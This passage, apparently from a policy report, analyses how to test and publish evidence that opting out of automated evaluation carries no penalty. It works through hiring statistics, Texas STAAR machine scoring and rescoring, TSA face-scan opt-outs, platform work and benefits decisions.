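The rule is also often wrong when groups are small. If the two routes were equally good, the 60 refusers would still get four interviews or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance, which is few enough for the rule to flag a disparity. If the human route halved their chances of an interview, the rule would miss it almost one time in five. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* similarly found that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair practices.

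The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the main federal law against job discrimination. OPM, the agency that oversees federal hiring, then removed references to them from its regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's published agenda projected a final decision in November on rescinding its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Employers can still calculate the ratio even if the guidelines are rescinded. New York City requires it in bias audits but sets no minimum passing ratio.

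### How little one vacancy can show

If refusers and other applicants had equal chances of an interview, luck would produce a gap at least as unlikely as 2 of 60 against 98 of 940 about 8% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%, so this one is not significant. A difference of one interview would change the figure considerably. It would have been about 2% if the employer had interviewed one refuser instead of two, and about 26% if it had interviewed three.

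The impact ratio is just as uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.1 to 1.3. The human route might have reduced refusers' chances by about 90% or increased them by about 30%.

A single vacancy would usually fail to reveal even a serious problem. If the human route cut refusers' chances from 10% to 5%, a comparison with 60 refusers would give a significant result only about one time in five. Researchers generally aim for a study that would detect a real difference 80% of the time, which they call 80% power. A standard formula gives the number of refusers needed:

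(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 15.7] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 170

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two selection rates vary by chance, and 15.7 is the number of other applicants for each refuser. The last term is the square of the difference the employer wants to detect, so finding a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

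At 60 refusers per vacancy, it takes about three vacancies to reach 170 refusers. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when the groups are so unequal, and a more conservative version gives about 250 refusers, or a little over four vacancies.

A test with many applicants can still provide weak evidence if few people are selected. In the micro1 experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior programming job, but only 70 reached the final interview. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for finalists from the AI interview process than for the others, but this gap could have been due to chance before the researchers adjusted for differences between candidates.

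An employer can combine results from several vacancies, but should first compare refusers with other applicants for the same job. Suppose it interviews 5% of applicants for an analyst job and 20% for a warehouse job, and refusers are more likely than others to apply for the analyst job. Their combined interview rate will be lower than other applicants' even if the employer treats them fairly for both jobs.

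### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose that in the next round the employer interviews 6 of 60 refusers and 94 of 940 others, so both rates are 10%. These equal rates don't show that the two routes are equivalent, because with so few refusers, their true chance of an interview could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The human route could be halving refusers' chances or doubling them.

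An employer that studies very few refusers will rarely find a significant difference, so it can pass this kind of test by collecting too little data. A non-inferiority test removes that advantage. The employer first sets a margin, the largest loss to refusers it would accept, and then has to show that the real loss is smaller. If the margin is two percentage points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss must lie below two points.

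The table shows how many refusers the employer would need for 80% power, assuming that both routes really select 10% of applicants.

| Largest loss the employer would accept | Refusers needed | Vacancies with 60 refusers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | About 300 | 5 |
| 3 percentage points | About 840 | 14 |
| 2 percentage points | About 1,900 | 31 |
| 1 percentage point | About 7,500 | 125 |

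Statistics can't determine the margin. A five-point margin is easy to test, but it would allow the human route to halve refusers' chances of an interview. The four-fifths rule would imply a margin of two points here, but ten points for a job in which half the applicants get interviews. The employer should set the margin before seeing any results, by asking how many lost interviews it could justify to the people who refuse, and should consult some of them or their representatives. It shouldn't widen the margin later to make up for having too little data.

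Most employers will never have 1,900 people refuse automated evaluation for similar jobs. They can still report how large a loss their data rule out, such as one of more than five points, and use a better-designed test to learn more from fewer people.

### Three stronger tests

#### Sending matched applications down both routes

Test applications separate the effect of the route from differences between the people who choose it. An employer or outside auditor could run the test as follows:

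1. Write pairs of fictitious applications with equivalent qualifications but different names, wording and past employers, so that the software does not flag them as duplicates.
2. Toss a coin to decide which application in each pair opts out.
3. Submit both to the same vacancy at about the same time, without telling the recruiters.
4. Record whether each gets an interview and how long the decision takes.
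5. Withdraw the applications before they take a place from a real applicant.

Only pairs in which one application succeeds and the other fails help show which route is better. With ordinary applications, which succeed 10% of the time on the automated route and 5% on the human one, most pairs would fail on both. The auditor would need about 440 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With applications strong enough to succeed 50% and 25% of the time, the auditor would need only about 60 pairs to detect the same halving of the success rate.

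The auditor should spread the pairs over several vacancies, because sending 60 pairs to one vacancy would give its readers 60 extra files and could cause the delay the test is meant to measure. A single pair would prove little, because in Privacy International's tests the same CV received noticeably different scores for identical copies of a job advert.

Fictitious applicants can't attend interviews, so this test covers only the first stage. It also can't show how real people who opt out fare if their applications differ from the invented ones.

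#### Grading the same files both ways

An employer can have people and software assess the same files and compare the results. It shouldn't run refusers' files through the software, even for research, because it promised not to score them. It can instead use files from the automated route, including those it mixed in with the refusers' files to hide who had refused.

The experiment by Avery and colleagues shows what level of agreement to expect. The AI's scores correlated with the recruiters' at 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. When four recruiters rated the same 100 people, their ratings correlated with each other at 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve and two assessors each pick the best 100 of 1,000 applicants, they would agree on about 28 people at a correlation of 0.43 and about 44 at 0.66. Low agreement with the software is therefore not evidence by itself that the human route is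 bad, since two good recruiters would also disagree about most of their choices.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the software read transcripts while the recruiters used the recordings. An employer that wants to compare their judgement should give both the same material.

To find out whether refusers lose interviews they deserved, the employer needs a separate panel to grade files from both groups:

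1. Take all 60 refusers' files and a random sample of 240 others.
2. Remove the scores, the readers' comments, the outcomes and anything that shows who refused.
3. Have people who played no part in the round grade all 300 files in random order.
4. Compare the interview rates of refusers and others who received similar grades.

At ten minutes a file, this takes 50 hours. Suppose the panel puts 12 refusers and 48 other applicants in its top fifth, and the employer had interviewed one of those 12 and 19 of those 48. The interview rates are 8% and 40%, a gap that would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the overall rates because it compares refusers with people the same graders considered equally good.

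If the panel's members share the readers' preferences, such as a liking for familiar universities, the test will miss any bias that comes from those preferences. The files of a few applicants whose grades were clearly out of line with their results deserve a closer look, whatever the overall figures are.

#### Assigning willing applicants at random

Random assignment gives the clearest comparison because the people on the two routes differ only by chance. An employer can't randomly assign someone who has refused the software, but many applicants may not mind which route they take. The form could offer a third answer, "Either is fine", and the notice could explain that a computer will choose a route at random for anyone who ticks it. The readers should receive the files assigned to them mixed with the refusers' files, without knowing which are which.

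Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take about 435 people on each route. If 300 applicants per vacancy ticked the third box, the employer would have enough after three vacancies. It should analyse everyone by the route it assigned them, including those who dropped out, because excluding them could make the groups different again. It should also divide the interview places in proportion to the number of applicants on each route. At micro1, both processes had 35 places, but one drew on almost three times as many applicants. By one of the researchers' estimates, that larger pool could have given its finalists a 4.5-point advantage in pass rates.

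The result applies to people who are happy with either route, and readers may find them easier to assess than people with unusual careers. The employer can learn more by comparing refusers with the volunteers it randomly assigned to the same readers. If refusers do worse, the difference comes from who they are or from how readers treat a refusal, and blind regrading can help separate the two. Jabarian and Henkel planned a similar comparison between people who chose an interviewer and people who were assigned one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that their main results leave out the group with a choice.

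### What a bias audit leaves out

A bias audit under New York City's law can't test an employer's opt-out because, like the selection rates ADP publishes, it covers only people the tool assessed. The city's rules require the audit to include the number of assessed people whose sex or race is unknown, but not the number of people the tool never assessed.

Leaving refusers out can also hide differences between men and women. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, 50 men and 170 women refuse, and the employer interviews no refusers.

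| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the tool assessed | 58 of 450 (12.9%) | 42 of 330 (12.7%) | 0.99 |
| Everyone who applied | 58 of 500 (11.6%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) | 0.72 |

The audit would correctly show that the tool treats men and women almost identically. But women who applied were much less likely than men to get an interview, and the ratio for all applicants is below four-fifths. Under the EEOC's questions and answers, an employer with several routes to a job should start by combining their results. An employer should therefore publish the ratio for all applicants beside the one from the audit.

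### What to publish

The employer should publish these figures with the interview rates its notice already links to, and update them at least once a year. It should give the number of people behind every percentage and a confidence interval for each comparison. Where few people refused, it should combine the figures for similar vacancies so that nobody can work out what happened to a particular applicant.

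| Figure to publish | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Number of applicants who chose each route, and the share who remember being offered a choice | Few refusals, and many applicants who never noticed the offer |
| Selection rate on each route, counting everyone who chose it | An impact ratio below 0.8 in several rounds |
| Selection rate among people with similar blind grades | Refusers chosen less often than others with the same grade |
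| Typical wait, longest wait, and files unread when the places were filled | Any unread files, or a wait that grows during the round |
| Share of people on each route who withdrew or whose applications were marked incomplete | A higher share among refusers |
| Share of interviewees from each route who received a job offer | Refusers who do much better than others, which suggests that readers were too strict |
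| Impact ratios by sex and race for all applicants, with both routes combined | A much lower ratio than in the bias audit |
| The non-inferiority margin, and the date the employer set it | No margin, or one set after the results were known |

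## Fitting the opt-out to schools, airports and public services

The quality of the human alternative matters more in schools and airports than in hiring, because people who refuse automated evaluation there can't switch to another provider. A job applicant who distrusts one employer's human alternative can apply to another employer, but a pupil can't sit another state's test, and a traveller who avoids one airport checkpoint will usually meet the same federal agency at the next.

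### Machine-scored answers in Texas schools

Texas tests most children in reading every year from third to eighth grade and again in high school. Since December 2023, software trained on answers scored by people has scored most of the written answers on these tests, known as STAAR. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the software must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other. It scores every answer on the English-language tests, and the agency then sends at least a quarter of them to people, whose scores replace the software's. People score every answer on the Spanish tests.

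People score a random sample of about 10% of answers to check the software. They also score answers with unusual features, such as words new to the software, and answers the software scores with low confidence, which often fall on the border between two scores. The human scorers can't see the software's score. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that software alone scored about 72% of the 9.7 million reading answers that spring. Essays of fewer than nine words got a zero without anyone reading them.

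Texas therefore offers human review, but families can ask for it only after the decision, and they have to go through the school district because only its testing staff can file the request. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, part of a manual for those staff, sets a $50 charge for the district if the score does not improve. The state never lowers a score on review.

That is still enough to deter some families. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) describes a Dallas high school where most pupils come from low-income families. Its principal, Ben Jones, thought parents were unlikely to risk $50. The district took the risk instead and submitted 59 of the school's tests for rescoring. Scores rose on 22, and seven pupils who had failed English turned out to have passed. The new results arrived weeks after the school year ended,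 and until then some pupils thought they might have to take a remedial class.

#### What the rescores show

Texas received 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026 (Menchaca, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, 2026). More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026, about 21% of the number of requests. At that success rate, a request costs a district about $40 on average. Rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written reading answers (San Angelo LIVE!, *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading*, 2026, a reprint of the same story).

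These figures don't show that the software scores worse than people. People had given 42% of the scores that rose in 2026. If people scored about 28% of all answers that year, as they did in 2024, their scores were more likely to rise than the software's. But people also get the borderline answers, so this isn't good evidence that they score worse than the software.

Because rescoring can't lower a score, the success rate makes the original scorer look worse. Suppose two careful readers disagree about 40% of the essays that districts submit, and the second reader is as likely to give a lower score as a higher one. If the state ignores the lower scores, 20% of the essays gain points, although neither reader is too harsh. A Texas appeals court made a similar point in 2025 when it ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. It said that rescoring shows whether the software and a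 person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

Chance disagreement of this kind could raise at most half the scores. In Dallas, scores rose on 85% of about 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and on nearly 40% they rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Either the district was very good at picking answers that had been scored too low, or the original scoring of that grade was too harsh. A random sample of third-grade answers, rescored by people who could also lower the scores, would help distinguish between these explanations.

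The agency estimates that having people score everything would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The extra cost is about $5 or $6 for each of the 3.2 million pupils who took the reading tests in spring 2026. Rescoring a single test costs more to organise than scoring in bulk, but the $50 fee is still high by comparison.

Since December 2025, Texas has had people rescore reading-test essays, without waiting for a request, when a pupil is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* (2025) requires free rescoring of this kind from the 2027–28 school year, when a new set of tests replaces STAAR. Automatic rescoring protects pupils whose parents have never heard of the scoring software. But it misses large errors, like those that seem to have affected some third graders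 in Dallas, because a pupil who loses four points may not be within one point of the next level. Pupils outside that margin still need a way to request rescoring.

#### Alternatives to remote proctoring

Universities that watch students through their webcams during exams face a similar problem. In February 2021 Cleveland State University told Aaron Ogletree, on the morning of a remote chemistry test, that a proctor would inspect his bedroom by webcam. He objected that he had confidential papers out but went through with the scan. In August 2022 a federal judge held that the scan was an unreasonable search. A later order barred the university from scanning his room unless it offered a reasonable alternative or obtained his express consent. Consent is a weak substitute for an alternative if a student gives it minutes before an exam that they can't take any other way. A person inspected the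 room, so the case concerns the surveillance that comes with remote proctoring rather than automated scoring.

Bavaria's 2020 rules made remote university exams voluntary and generally required universities to offer an in-person exam within the same exam period, so a student who refused the webcam had to travel but did not have to wait a term.

### Refusing a face scan at the airport

At many American airports, a camera at the security checkpoint compares a traveller's face with the photo on their identity document. Although this is an identity check and doesn't score or rank travellers, it is a useful example of an opt-out because they have an advertised right to refuse and must use it in front of an officer with power over them.

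The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, said in June 2025 that anyone could decline the photo and have their identity checked another way. It said declining would not take longer or make them lose their place in line.

Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) report how opting out of TSA scans worked for travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. They wrote their report, *Comply to Fly?*, for the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that wants TSA to halt the scans. Of the 420 people whose survey answers they analysed, 411 said whether they had asked to opt out.

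| What happened | Travellers |
|---|---|
| Asked and succeeded | 195 |
| Asked and failed | 29 |
| Asked, but could not tell whether it had worked | 13 |
| Did not know they could ask | 83 |
| Were scanned before they could ask | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Did not ask, and reported no obstacle | 8 |

Of the people who asked to opt out of the scan, 82% were able to. But 166 of the 174 who did not ask reported an obstacle, so TSA can't treat them as having accepted the scan.

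These travellers are not a representative sample of the public. The group recruited them through a campaign that also told people about the right to refuse, so other travellers probably refuse less often. People who had a bad experience also had more reason to respond. Of the 192 who described how officers treated them, 130 reported negative treatment, but that is less than a third of all 420 travellers.

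The individual accounts show that a traveller's experience of opting out depends heavily on the officer. One traveller in Las Vegas asked to opt out, was told "That's fine" and went through. In San Francisco, two officers in turn lacked the tool for checking a document by hand, and the traveller waited about ten minutes. Another 27 people said officers set them aside for extra manual screening after they opted out.

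The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published a staff report on the scans in May 2025. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) adds that the government had not done a privacy review that its own rules required. According to The Washington Times (2025), the board found that face recognition can match people to their documents better than human screeners can. The manual check may therefore be less accurate, but it still gets people to their flights. According to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*, the staff report also found that an officer had wrongly told a US senator that opting out would cause delays.

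The TSA identified only 97 complaints about face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, but its complaint system had no category for them. As with New York City's helpline, the count was low partly because it was hard to complain.

An officer at a counter hears the refusal directly, so the methods that keep interviewers from learning about an opt-out won't work there. The agency has to make the choice routine instead. Officers could ask every traveller "Photo or manual check?" and keep the camera off until they hear the answer. Every desk would need the tool for a manual check. The agency could then send test travellers through the same checkpoints, have half of them refuse the photo, and compare how long each group takes and how often officers pull its members aside for extra screening.

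### When there is nowhere else to go

Drivers and couriers who find work through an app can't refuse its software and keep working, because the software assigns the jobs. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, but it doesn't give workers an opt-out. The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply in writing within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. That protection would be useful wherever a human review is offered as an alternative to automated evaluation, since a reviewer who fears a manager's reaction will find it safest to agree with the software.

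The right to a review does not in itself keep the account open. A driver who earns €600 a week could lose €1,200 during a two-week wait for a reply. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Where a country has missed the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. It is too early to know how often reviews will restore an account.

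A benefits office has more power over claimants than any platform has over its users, because claimants can't go to a competitor. An employer that doesn't offer evaluation by a person can at least tell applicants that its software scores everyone, and they can decide not to apply. If a benefits office offered the same choice, claimants would have to accept the software or lose their income. The office should therefore offer evaluation by a person for as long as it uses the software.

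The office also shouldn't rely on claimants to ask for a human decision. Suppose it handles 10,000 claims a month and its software recommends stopping 400 payments. If a person spends 30 minutes on each of those 400 cases, the work takes 200 hours a month, which requires three readers if each reads for four hours a day over 20 working days. Reading all 10,000 claims would require 63 readers. With three readers, the office can have a person decide every case in which someone might lose money, and it can keep paying until that person has decided. The readers should form a view of the file before they see the software's recommendation, as Texas's human scorers work without seeing the software's score.

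If the office checked only the software's recommendations to stop a payment, it would miss people whose payments the software set too low. Those people need a free review on request, and the office should check a random sample of the remaining claims to find errors nobody has noticed.

### When the evaluation repeats

A job applicant meets a given employer's software once or twice, but a Texas pupil takes about eight reading tests by the end of tenth grade, and an app may evaluate a driver every day. If each test had a 2% chance of an error serious enough to matter, about 15% of pupils would have at least one such error over eight tests. A small penalty for refusing would also add up over repeated evaluations.

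People who face repeated evaluation shouldn't have to opt out each time. An organisation can save their choice and let them change it, but it then holds a list of people who refuse. Some travellers in the airport survey said officers told them they would be put on a list for opting out. TSA can avoid creating one by asking everyone at each checkpoint, which is reasonable there because answering takes a few seconds. A school or platform that must keep the choice on file should limit its use as the no-penalty clause does, and store it apart from pupils' results or drivers' ratings.

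Repetition also makes penalties easier to find. A platform can compare a driver's hourly pay before and after the driver opts out of a kind of scoring, such as a rating that affects job offers. This controls for many of the differences between people who refuse and people who don't. Pay also varies with the season, so the platform should compare any change with that of similar drivers who did not opt out.

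### When the person is a child

A child depends on adults to notice the software, object to it and follow up. In Texas, this takes a parent or teacher with doubts and a district willing to risk the rescoring fee. *H.B. No. 4390* (Davis, 2025), a bill introduced in the Texas legislature, proposed telling parents in writing when a machine had graded their child's answers. If the child had failed, parents could have requested a free rescore without software. Notice would help parents who have the time and confidence to respond, but other parents' children would still depend on their school.

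Schools should therefore make the strongest protections automatic for children and reserve the opt-out for objections that vary from family to family, such as how a company uses a child's writing. Both should be free. A district can also request rescores for all pupils whose test scores are far below their classwork, so that getting a rescore doesn't depend on a parent's persistence.

Staff have to apply a family's choice to the child as well as the adult. One traveller in the airport survey declined a scan, but the officer photographed their child without permission. A school could avoid similar mistakes by recording the choice in the testing system before the exam, so that teachers don't have to remember it and classmates don't learn of it.

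Parents can reasonably decide whether a third grader opts out of automated scoring, but a sixteen-year-old should have a say about an exam that affects graduation. If the student and parents disagree, the school should start with a human scorer, because it can still run the software later if they agree to it, but it can't undo an automated evaluation.
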